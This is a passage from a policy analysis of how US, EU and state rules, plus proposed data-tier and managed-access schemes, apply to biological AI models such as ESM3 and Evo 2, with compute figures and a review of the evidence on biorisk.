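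Small modifications would also be hard to regulate under the Act. If someone retrained ESM3-open on viral data, the guidelines would normally make them responsible as a provider only if the retraining used more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

### The position after the 2026 amendments

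The amendments of July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties and added bans on some AI-generated sexual imagery. The Commission's original proposal for the amendments did not change the definition of a general-purpose model or the systemic-risk test in Article 51. Qureshi and colleagues, writing in 2026, still treat the July 2025 guidelines as current and say that the Commission could designate ESM3, not that it has.

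If the Commission changed its mind, EvolutionaryScale might not have to comply immediately. Developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into line with the Act. EvolutionaryScale released ESM3 more than a year before the 2025 cut-off, so it would probably get the extra time.

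## The lower US reporting threshold for biological models

The EU AI Act's general-purpose duties can apply to a protein model only if the model counts as general-purpose. For about fifteen months, the United States avoided that problem by naming biological models directly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to report to the government on any AI model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as protein or DNA sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 FLOP.

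### What developers had to report

Section 4.2(b) of the order (Federal Register, 2023) sets out the two thresholds. The lower one applied to any model trained "using primarily biological sequence data". Both figures were provisional, and the order required the Secretary of Commerce to replace them with technical conditions and keep those up to date.

Companies had to give the federal government, through the Department of Commerce, information on three subjects:

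- **Training.** They had to describe current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers.
- **Weights.** They had to state who owned and held the model's weights, and how they kept them secure.
- **Tests.** They had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, and any steps they had taken in response.

Until the government's standards institute published guidance on red-team tests, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop or use. The order also listed tests of whether a model could find software flaws or replicate itself, which make sense for a chatbot but not for a protein model.

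These were only duties to report, and the order gave Commerce no power to stop a release. Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President collect information from industry for national defence. A developer that had never tested its protein model for misuse would have had little to report under the third heading. Many developers were probably in this position, since a later survey by the research organisation Epoch AI found documented risk assessments for only 2.5% of 1,196 AI models in biology.

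The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyber-attacks. The provisional threshold was 10^26 FLOP, with no lower threshold for biological models. A foreign laboratory could have rented American computers to train a protein model with 10^24 FLOP without the cloud company having to report it under that rule.

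### Why the threshold was a thousand times lower

The order gave no reason for choosing 10^23. The reason is probably that biological models use far less compute than chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed all of them. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, published soon after the order, estimates that the Chinese protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. 10^23 was therefore close to the compute used by the largest biological models of the time, much as the general threshold of 10^26 was slightly above the compute used by the largest chatbots.

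The largest biological model in the comparison below is Evo 2, which works with DNA. Its figure comes from the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. The ESM3 figures come from Hayes and colleagues, and the other two come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^23 (US order, biology) | Compared with 10^25 (EU presumption) | Compared with 10^26 (US order, general) |
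|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 2.25 × 10^24 | 22.5 times | 23% | 2.3% |
| ESM3, large version | 1.07 × 10^24 | 10.7 times | 11% | 1.1% |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | about 6 × 10^23 | 6 times | 6% | 0.6% |
| ESM2-15B | between 10^22 and 10^23 | 10–100% | 0.1–1% | 0.01–0.1% |
| ESM3-open | 2.7 × 10^21 | 2.7% | 0.03% | 0.003% |

Evo 2 would have needed about 44 times as much training compute to reach the general US threshold. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describes Evo 2 as double the size of the large ESM3. That is true of compute, but Evo 2 has fewer parameters (40 billion, compared with 98 billion for the large ESM3).

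A training run of 10^23 FLOP is also within reach of a fairly small organisation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in around a week. At that rate, 10^23 would take about ten weeks. The order separately required owners of very large computing clusters to report them, but only from roughly 6,000 times the capacity of those 16 chips, so someone training a biological model could stay well below that threshold.

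### Which models the clause covered

In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI writes that the biological threshold may apply to only one existing model, but his appendix names three: xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica.

The lower number is probably closer to the legal position. Galactica is a language model trained mostly on text and partly on biological data, so Epoch AI thinks it fell outside the clause. Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap developed xTrimoPGLM-100B, and an American reporting duty would not normally apply to them. That leaves only the largest version of ESM3.

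Galactica also shows a weakness in the word "primarily". Epoch AI points out that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically learns from around ten trillion tokens, while public databases hold about seven billion protein sequences. If each sequence averaged 300 amino acids, they would total about two trillion tokens, or a fifth of the training data. A model could train on all of them and still not count as primarily biological. The 10^26 threshold would then apply, and the model would not have to be reported, even if it did better at biology than a smaller model that was covered.

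A developer could also arrange this on purpose. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) warns that definitions based on the share of biological data are easy to manipulate. A company with 600 billion tokens of protein data could add 700 billion tokens of ordinary text, reducing the biological share to 46%. This would roughly double the cost of training, so few developers would do it just to avoid reporting, but some might if the duties were heavier.

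The share of a model's training data that is biological is also a poor measure of danger, because a small amount of data on human viruses may add more risk than a large amount on soil bacteria. The order treated the two alike.

### The draft rule and the revocation

In January 2024 Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as possible developers of models covered by the order. That September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, companies would notify Commerce of any training run above 10^26 FLOP that they had carried out or planned for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer Commerce's questions.

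The text of the proposed regulation did not include the lower threshold for biological models. Commerce had not abandoned that threshold, and said in the accompanying notice that it would deal with models above 10^23 in "a separate survey", but it gave no date or questions for the survey.

This made the proposal easier to administer. Commerce estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, all of them technology companies with ample resources. A biological rule would have covered a more varied group, including universities. Commerce had partly prepared for this by defining "company" to include academic institutions and research centres.

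The department never finalised the rule. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 (The White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Evo 2, the largest biological model in the comparison, came out the following month. The biological threshold was so short-lived that there is little evidence of how it worked in practice. There is more evidence on whether compute was the right thing to measure.

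### Whether compute predicts danger in biology

Halstead accepts that compute strongly predicts what a chatbot can do. Chatbots mostly share a design and learn from similar text, so a model with a hundred times the compute will usually be more capable in general. Biological tools vary much more. One may predict a protein's shape, another may design a molecule, and another may estimate whether a virus could evade a vaccine. A large model that predicts protein shapes may be less dangerous than a small one that estimates vaccine evasion. Halstead therefore expects compute to predict risk less reliably for these tools, though he calls the strength of the link an open question.

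The evidence mostly supports him. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, the survey of 1,196 models, concludes that compute doesn't appear to be the main constraint on biological AI. Progress depends more on the amount and quality of data, and Epoch AI suspects that compute may matter even less for abilities related to misuse. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the top protein language models, such as the ESM family, used about ten times as much compute as the top specialised models, such as AlphaFold, though few biologists would consider them ten times as capable.

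ESM3 supports the same conclusion, since two specialised programs beat its medium version at designing binding proteins. Removing viral data from ESM3-open would also hardly change its FLOP count.

Compute is of some use to a regulator comparing models of the same kind. For example, xTrimoPGLM-100B beat the smaller ESM2-15B on most benchmark tasks, and Epoch AI's earlier report found that protein language models had improved a great deal with larger training runs. The order's biological threshold was thus reasonable for ranking protein language models against each other, but poor for comparing them with the many other tools in biology.

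Defenders of thresholds reply that compute doesn't have to measure danger precisely. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the order's figures as a way to identify models that warrant additional scrutiny. If a threshold is only a first filter, the developer of a harmless model that crosses it has to file some paperwork, and the government can take no further action after reviewing the tests. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts. Scher and colleagues would prefer to base limits on a model's capabilities, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict those in advance.

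This is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold covers harmless models, but a weaker one to the complaint that it misses dangerous ones, because a model that falls below the threshold gets no further review. Missing a dangerous model is also more serious in biology if the developer publishes the weights.

A lower threshold would miss fewer dangerous models but cover far more models overall. Epoch AI could find training compute for only a small subset of the models in its survey, partly because biological models have so many different designs. The figures it found ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. Universities produced most of the models in the survey. Commerce expected its proposed rule to take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if all 15 had to report. A large technology company could easily absorb that work, but a university group might have to give it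 to a doctoral student.

Fine-tuning makes the problem worse, because further training on a small dataset can add a specialised ability with a tiny fraction of the original compute. About a fifth of the models in the survey (253) are fine-tuned versions of an existing model, most often one from the ESM-2 family. A regulator who counted only the compute used for fine-tuning would miss nearly all such models. Including the original training would mean treating every student project built on a large model as a large model itself.

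A fixed threshold also becomes less strict as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. If biology followed the same trend, a developer could match a 10^23 FLOP model from 2023 with about 4 × 10^21 FLOP three years later. The trend towards bigger training runs, which would bring more models above the threshold, seems to have slowed. Epoch AI found that training compute for biological models grew eight- to tenfold a year up to early 2024. If it had grown eightfold a year from the level of xTrimoPGLM-100B in mid-2023, the largest models would have reached about 10^26 FLOP by early 2026. The largest in the survey, which includes general models from early 2026, were still around 10^24 FLOP.

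As a different first step, Halstead proposes that a government list the capabilities that would be most dangerous in a biological tool and estimate how much risk each would create. Its experts would then read the published research to judge which existing tools have these capabilities. They would run no experiments, to avoid the hazards of testing, and would keep the results private. A worrying result could lead to closer tests, advice to developers or, eventually, a requirement to get approval before publishing the riskiest tools.

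Such a review could find a dangerous small model that any practical compute threshold would miss, but usually only after publication, when others may already have copied the weights. A government could combine the two methods by using reviews to identify the kinds of tool that need watching, then requiring developers to report before they train or release a new tool of those kinds. Candace S.Y. (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, also favours duties linked to capability thresholds, but stresses that the risk depends on the user's expertise, intentions and access to a laboratory as well.

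### State laws and federal plans since the revocation

States have since passed their own laws on advanced AI, but the leading ones, in California and New York, don't have a lower threshold for biological models, so neither covers a biological model trained with 10^24 FLOP.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers "frontier models", defined as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting compute used for later fine-tuning. The biological model would have used 1% of that. Even if it passed the compute threshold, it might not meet the definition, because SB 53 also requires a foundation model to be trained on a broad dataset, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A protein model might meet the last condition if a court counted different tasks within biology, but its developer could reasonably argue that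 it doesn't meet the other two.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, also set its threshold at 10^26 operations and required the training compute to have cost more than $100 million. It also covered smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model, a technique called distillation. That provision wouldn't normally cover a protein model, which learns from databases of sequences. Unlike SB 53, this version didn't require the larger models to be general, so it could have applied to a biological model that met both the compute and cost thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law.

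Legislators in both states were worried about biological weapons. SB 53 requires the largest developers to plan for catastrophic risks, including expert-level help in making a biological weapon, but only when that help comes from a frontier model. A specialised model could give an attacker more useful help with a design without being covered by the law.

A law that names biological models can still miss them if its compute threshold is too high. In April 2024 four senators, including Mitt Romney and Jack Reed, published a framework for federal oversight of models above 10^26 FLOP. It expressly included models intended for bioengineering, but all the biological models compared here used less than a thirtieth of that amount.

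The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, a leading role in evaluating frontier AI for national security risks, including biological ones. The plan's biosecurity measures mostly concerned companies that make synthetic DNA, and it did not restore a reporting threshold for biological models. The Center for Health Security argued in its guide to the plan that CAISI should also evaluate biological models that pose risks comparable to those of frontier systems, though it thought very few currently did. CAISI could do this without new legislation if developers cooperated, but it could not compel them to. The revoked order, by contrast, had made reporting compulsory.

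### Proposals that would exempt narrow systems

Some of the people most worried about advanced AI would reverse the order's approach by restricting general-purpose training and giving narrow systems more freedom. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an international agreement along these lines. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction, so they want to stop its development while letting people keep today's AI and build useful specialised systems.

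Their agreement would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The United States and China would lead the coalition and share control of its technical body. That body could make exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and anything else its director-general considered safe, subject to a veto by either country. An exception could permit a run above 10^24 under supervision, or create a presumption in favour of approving a smaller one.

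The obvious way to cheat is to call a general-purpose model a medical one. The draft would make this difficult. Before a training run above 10^22, the country would have to give the technical body access to all the training code and data and estimate the compute the run would use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and would check that it used only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could later ask for copies of the partly trained model and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. To stop developers from training elsewhere in secret, countries would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers would help uncover banned research.

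The training data would probably be the inspectors' best evidence. They could easily spot a model that was declared as a protein design tool but trained on millions of novels and web pages. The list of approved techniques would help less, because many protein models use the same transformer design as chatbots. The disclosures would also be a serious burden for a drug company, whose data may be its most valuable property. To reduce that burden, the draft includes access logs, safeguards against copying and a ban on inspectors removing data from the site, but a company might still hesitate to show its work to two rival governments.

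Under the agreement's thresholds, a developer would need an exception to train a biological model like Evo 2 or the large ESM3, which both used more than 10^24 FLOP. A model like xTrimoPGLM-100B would need approval, and one like ESM3-open could be trained without supervision. Although the agreement is meant to spare narrow systems, by default it would treat the largest biological models far more strictly than Biden's order did.

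Whether they got an exception would depend on what the director-general meant by "safe". Scher and colleagues wrote the agreement mainly to prevent superintelligence, and a protein model does little to bring that closer, so Evo 2 looks safe by that standard. It looks less safe when judged by whether someone could use it to design a virus, but the draft has no separate test for that. The inspectors would have access to the data they needed to check, but they would be experts in AI training and might not know which viral sequences mattered.

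In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, similarly proposes the strictest rules for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and lighter rules for systems that lack some of these. A protein model would get lighter rules because it is neither autonomous nor general. This makes sense if the main fear is losing control of AI, but it does not address deliberate misuse of a narrow tool.

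Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't currently have the political will for their proposed agreement. The agreement would also leave all training below 10^22 FLOP unsupervised, including the training of most of the small specialised tools that worried Halstead.

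## The genome model Evo 2 and control over data and access

In February 2025 an American research institute published Evo 2, a large DNA model. No law required a review before release, so the developers themselves decided what to leave out of its training data, how to test it and who could have access to it. They left out the genomes of many viruses and made the model available to everyone.

### What Evo 2 does

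The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in Palo Alto, California, built Evo 2 with Nvidia and scientists from Stanford and two University of California campuses. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025) reports that training took several months on more than 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

DNA is a chain of chemical units that biologists write with four letters. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes Evo 2, a model that treats each letter as a token and learns by predicting the next one. The full version was trained on 9.3 trillion letters from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. It can take in a million letters at once, which lets it relate distant parts of a genome to each other.

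Evo 2's letter predictions can also be used to judge mutations. A researcher compares the probability that the model gives to the normal sequence with the probability it gives to the changed one. Evolution tends to remove harmful changes, so a sharp fall suggests that the mutation does damage. On a standard set of human mutations, Evo 2 ranked fourth at judging single-letter changes in the parts of genes that code for proteins, and first on changes elsewhere. The researchers also trained a small classifier on top of Evo 2 to recognise harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Its area under the curve, the measure on which Epic's sepsis model scored poorly, was 0.95.

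Evo 2 can also generate DNA sequences. Given the first 10,500 letters of a very small bacterial genome, it produced sequences as long as the whole genome. Nearly 70% of the genes in them resembled known protein families, compared with 18% for an earlier Evo model. The researchers checked these sequences only with other software, so it is unknown whether a cell could live with one as its genome.

In another experiment, Brixi and colleagues paired Evo 2 with two programs that predict which stretches of DNA a cell will leave open for use. Evo 2 generated short pieces of DNA, the other programs scored them, and Evo 2 continued from the best. They used this method to spell "EVO2" in Morse code as a pattern of open and closed DNA, and they expect it to work for other properties that existing models can predict well. Evo 2's capabilities therefore depend partly on software its developers don't control,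 so testing Evo 2 alone gives an incomplete picture.

Evo 2's developers released the weights, the training data and all the code under an open-source licence, along with a simple web version. None of the regulators in the earlier cases had reason to intervene, because Arc was not selling a medical device, sending orders to an exchange or testing a drug on people. The European Commission's test for general-purpose models probably excludes Evo 2, like the large ESM3, because neither generates human language.

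### Leaving viruses out of the training data

The developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals, plants and fungi. They kept the genomes of viruses that infect only bacteria. They wanted to publish a model that couldn't help anyone design a virus harmful to people. They worked with outside experts, some of whom, after the first Evo model's release, had warned about accidents and misuse.

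They then tested the effect in three ways. First, they measured perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token. It is 1 for a perfect model and 4 for one that guesses blindly among four letters. Evo 2's perplexity was high on the excluded kinds of virus. Second, they compared its predictions about mutations in human virus proteins with laboratory measurements and found no correlation. Third, they tried to make it produce human virus proteins, and its output matched the real ones about as well as random guesses would.

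By this evidence, the exclusion worked better than the filtering of ESM3-open, which kept some ability to predict mutations in viral proteins. But ESM3 was poor at viral proteins even before the filtering, so part of Evo 2's weakness may be due to the difficulty of modeling viruses rather than the missing data. The developers cautioned that the exclusion might stop being effective once other people could modify the model, and later research supports this.

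Excluding these viruses from Evo 2's training data also limits the model's use in legitimate science. It will be of little help to a team working on a vaccine against a human virus, and probably of little help to a plant scientist studying a virus that attacks wheat. Arc accepted this limitation voluntarily, and the developer of the next model could decide differently.

### Why duties for chatbot makers fit badly

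A handful of technology companies make the leading chatbots, so a government can ask each for the same promises and notice if one breaks them. Biological tools come from many research groups in many countries, and Halstead expects voluntary promises to hold less well among so many developers. Legal duties would also be harder to enforce, because a group that disliked one country's rules could work in another. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) had already argued that proposals written for language models would be less effective for these tools, which need less computing power and often have open-source developers.

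Chatbot makers are also expected to build in safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests and closing the accounts of people who make them. Those measures work while the model stays on the company's servers. Biologists, by contrast, generally expect each other to publish their models, and Halstead reports that users can download, modify and run the vast majority of leading biological tools. Users can usually remove safeguards from a downloaded model easily and cheaply. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of the biological findings in the International AI Safety Report, reports that only 3% of 375 tools have any safeguards.

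Testing is the other common duty. When testers try to get weapons advice out of a chatbot, they are mostly checking whether it will give a novice information that experts already have. Testers of a biological tool may have to find out whether it can produce something nobody knows, such as a design for a new virus. If it can, the test would create the information that the rule was meant to keep out of circulation. Confirming that the design worked would take expensive and possibly dangerous laboratory experiments.

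Evo 2's developers partly avoided this problem by measuring how well the model reproduced known viral proteins. A high score would have revealed a danger without producing a new design. Tests like this can show that a model is weak in some area, but not whether a strong model's new designs would work, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

Having many developers makes any rule hard to enforce, but their habit of releasing models openly is an argument for legal duties, since voluntary safeguards do little when so few developers use them. Halstead thinks governments that want safeguards will have to rely heavily on regulation. Legal duties would need to apply before a developer publishes a model.

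### The Global Risk Index

Halstead proposed regular reviews of published research as a safer alternative. Toby Webster and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe published a review of this kind, the *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, in September 2025.

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) divides the tools into eight categories, ranging from protein engineering to the planning and automation of experiments. The research team found 1,131 tools, developed in 76 countries, and chose 57 of the most advanced, from 24 countries, for closer assessment. The team judged what each tool could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it, and combined these judgements into one score.

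RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning that each needed a follow-up assessment. Eight of the red tools (61.5%) were fully open source, so anyone could download them.

The share of red tools among all biological tools is probably much lower than 23%, because the team picked the 57 for being advanced. The 13 red tools are about 1% of the 1,131 found, though the team did not score the rest in the same depth. A red rating reflects what a tool could contribute to misuse and how available it is, not how likely an attack is.

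*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, points out that the Index doesn't name the tools it assessed. That fits Halstead's advice to keep such results private, but other scientists can't check the ratings, and a university can't look up whether it is hosting a red tool.

Reviews of published work have two further limits. They will soon be out of date unless someone repeats them, since most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. Some companies also publish little. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) names Isomorphic Labs and Nabla as firms that give outsiders no access to their latest models, and reports that private datasets increasingly drive progress. *The time window before biological AI spreads* makes a similar point about data that outsiders can't inspect, and argues for evaluating models before their release.

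RAND is building an observatory to keep the ratings current. Software will search for new tools and screen them, and experts will review the important ones. RAND will publish summaries and share the details only with trusted governments. Developers will also get a calculator that estimates the risk of a planned tool and suggests safeguards, which could help small laboratories that have no biosecurity expert. But neither the Index nor the observatory has any legal power, so a developer who gets a red result can still publish the tool.

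### Tiered controls on new data

Excluding data from a model protects the public only as long as other developers also exclude it. A group of researchers therefore wants to control the most sensitive data before it reaches developers. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* that February, makes the case for this. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by several of the same people, sets out the details. Jassi Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard, who co-wrote the companion paper, had also worked on Evo 2.

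They argue that computing power and coding skill are getting easier to obtain, while good data on how pathogens behave still takes money, laboratories and expertise to produce. Fewer people make this data than could train a model on it, so the data is a better place for controls.

The companion paper sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The names echo the safety levels of laboratories, but the two systems are unrelated.

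| Level | Kind of data | Condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as their genomes | Managed access, with activity logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | Data on certain traits of animal viruses, such as which species they infect | Proof of identity and a physical security key |
| 3 | Data on certain traits of human viruses, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the intended use, inside a secure computing environment |
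| 4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening before any access, with the strictest monitoring |

At levels 3 and 4, the data would stay in a trusted research environment, a secure system where scientists can work with data but not remove it. England's OpenSAFELY works this way with patients' medical records. A vaccine researcher would apply by describing the project, send in code to run on the data, and receive the results once they had been checked. If the researcher trained a model on the most hazardous data, the model's weights would also have to stay inside. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that existing environments are unproven for large AI training runs.

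They also suggest that a data provider could watch for unusual behaviour, such as a large download in the week before someone leaves a job. It could also plant decoy records that no legitimate project would need, so that opening one triggers an alert. But providers don't yet know what normal use looks like, and a badly designed decoy could end up in somebody's research.

Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules. The scientist leading a project would classify its data before collecting any. An institutional or regional committee would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board would handle the most worrying experiments. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

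**What is restricted.** The rules would cover only newly created data. They would apply to all scientists, including those in private companies.

Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral authority to enforce the rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funds much of the world's medical research, already sets rules on laboratory safety and genetic privacy. But they argue that it is unsuitable because its biosafety guidelines bind only institutions that take its money, so a privately funded company can ignore them, and because it funds much of the research it would have to police. If Congress were slow to act, they would accept NIH rules as a temporary measure. They don't specify penalties for breaking the rules.

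Secure environments are expensive, especially with enough computing power for AI. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for building one, with user fees supporting its running costs. Delays could hinder research more than the expense. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request, and scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions with little chance of appeal. The proposal includes deadlines and appeals in response to these problems.

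*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) argues that the tiers might have restricted much of the early research data on the coronavirus, which scientists around the world needed immediately. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting restrictions on any pathogen that causes a significant outbreak. This exemption would answer most of the objection if someone made the decision within days. It wouldn't help with research before an outbreak, when scientists are studying related viruses and don't yet know which one will matter.

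The definitions also need work. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US policy for asking scientists whether a result is "reasonably anticipated", a phrase they consider too vague for consistent decisions. But their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 use the same phrase. They call the tiers preliminary and would leave the Board to specify virus families, data types and quantities.

The tiers are based on the uncertain scientific assumption that a model needs data on how viruses behave, and not just their genomes, to acquire the most dangerous capabilities. Some models already predict aspects of viral fitness from sequences alone. If future models can infer a great deal from ordinary genomes, controls on levels 3 and 4 will achieve less, and Bloomfield and colleagues say they would have to revise the scheme.

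Restricting only new data leaves decades of public research open, which spares scientists most of the burden but means the controls would take years to have much effect. The controls would also need to be international, since data published in one country is available everywhere. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data after a conference marking the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) says the researchers endorsed the framework itself, but the companion paper presents the tiers as a way to help design the controls they had called for.

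Developers could find data controls easier to accept than controls on models. If the most sensitive data were secure, publishing a model like Evo 2 would be less worrying, and its developers could keep releasing their work openly.

### Managed access to tools

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that also works on biological threats, instead proposes controlling who gets the finished model. Carter and Butchello (2026) set out the proposal in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* after interviewing developers, funders and other experts.

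Carter and Butchello's framework sets looser conditions for using a model through an application programming interface (API) than for downloading its weights, because the developer cannot control what people do with downloaded weights. API users, such as customers of the larger ESM3 models, send requests to the developer's server, so the developer can watch for odd patterns of use.

| Risk level | Who can have the full model | Who can use it through an API |
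|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to need it |

The developer decides the level, ideally with help from biosecurity experts. For example, a tool that predicts whether two proteins will interact belongs at level 1. A tool trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens, which its makers have validated with new experiments, belongs at level 4. The level rises if a tool was trained on new laboratory data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many kinds of organism.

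Evo 2 most resembles the example for level 2, a broad biological model that nobody has validated in the laboratory. At that level, anyone could use the web version, but only people with a recognisable affiliation could download the weights. Arc made both available to everyone. The missing viral data might justify treating Evo 2 as level 1, but a developer applying the framework would have little guidance on this.

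Higher levels require stricter checks. At level 2, the developer confirms an email address or phone number and an institution. At level 3, it might hold a video call or ask for official identification, and look for publications or other signs that the person works in science. At level 4, it also examines the project, for instance by reading the grant documents or contacting a colleague. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes three tiers of similar checks, modelled on the rules that require banks to verify their customers. The paper favours checking users because filters on a model's output can't reliably predict what a new biological design will do.

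No public authority enforces the NTI framework, so developers would apply it voluntarily and rely on licences that limit or forbid sharing. A licence gives a developer grounds to sue someone who leaks the weights, but it won't recover the leaked copies. Funders have more influence. Carter and Butchello want them to offer cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly, and to pay for shared platforms that would host models and check users.

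Those platforms matter because managing access takes considerable work. Many interviewees thought that simple registration would not burden users much, but a laboratory with little money and frequent staff changes might struggle to maintain it for years. Levels 3 and 4 require trained people to assess strangers. Restrictions can also interfere with science, since other researchers may need the full model to reproduce a result or build on it. Carter and Butchello would treat both as legitimate reasons for access.

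Legitimacy checks can also be unfair. An honest scientist at a new institute in a poorer country may have no well-known employer and few publications, and so pass less easily than a professor at a famous university. Carter and Butchello ask for flexible criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted a person, not an automatic check, to make the decision. They also argue that an API can widen access, because a scientist without powerful computers or programming skills can't do much with a file of weights.

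Some companies already work this way. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 online but gives the weights only to noncommercial users, and EvolutionaryScale split access to ESM3 similarly. These companies have commercial reasons to keep control of their best models. Academic groups usually benefit more when as many people as possible download their work, so companies will join a voluntary scheme before the most open developers do.

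### How much the tools add to the risk

Whether these controls are worthwhile depends on how much biological tools would help an attacker. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025, first released as a draft in 2024), Aidan Peppin and colleagues reviewed the published research on chatbots and biological tools. They found that the studies were at an early stage, often speculative and sometimes weak in method, and concluded that the available evidence did not point to an immediate risk. They called for better experiments and did not claim that future tools would be safe.

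Later work supports part of their case. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, says current biological models have limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease. Teran's spring 2026 survey found that biological foundation models still generalised poorly, particularly when predicting the effects of viral mutations or handling cases unlike their training data. Halstead adds that novices are unlikely to use biological tools successfully because they need both scientific knowledge and programming skill, though general-purpose AI that operates the tools could change that.

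The 13 tools rated red in the Global Risk Index are evidence on the other side. RAND says several of them could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. Bloomfield also points out, in Fordham Now's *Could AI Be Used to Make Bioweapons?*, that scientists now have the first viruses designed by AI. These viruses infect only bacteria, but they are a real advance on sequences that other software merely rates as plausible.

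The two sides are partly answering different questions. Peppin and colleagues asked whether there was good evidence that AI had raised the real-world risk, while the Index assessed which tools had capabilities that someone could misuse. A tool can deserve a red rating yet hardly change the chance of an attack, because an attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Peppin and colleagues also wrote before the Index came out, so they could not consider its ratings.

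Foundation models perform poorly on viruses, which is reassuring about Evo 2 but not about the whole field. Teran reports that purpose-built tools still beat large foundation models on specific tasks. A small program trained on detailed measurements of one family of viruses may therefore be more worrying than a model of all life. American and European laws based on compute or generality would not cover the small program.

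This favours the two proposals over those laws, since both are based on what a tool has learned or can do rather than on its size. It also favours applying them narrowly. The evidence is too weak to justify registration for every protein model, and a mistaken restriction on vaccine research could lead to deaths. The evidence is stronger for the top data levels and the riskiest tools, where fewer scientists would be restricted and a mistaken release could not be reversed. Voluntary managed access is an easy way to start, but it can't bind a developer who prefers to publish. A legislature would have to grant that power, because no existing regulator has both the authority over biological models and the expertise to judge them.

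## Screening of DNA synthesis orders

A model like Evo 2 produces DNA sequences as text. Someone has to turn a sequence into physical DNA before it can do harm, and most laboratories pay a specialist company to do this. Governments could therefore regulate these companies instead of the model.

### What a supplier checks

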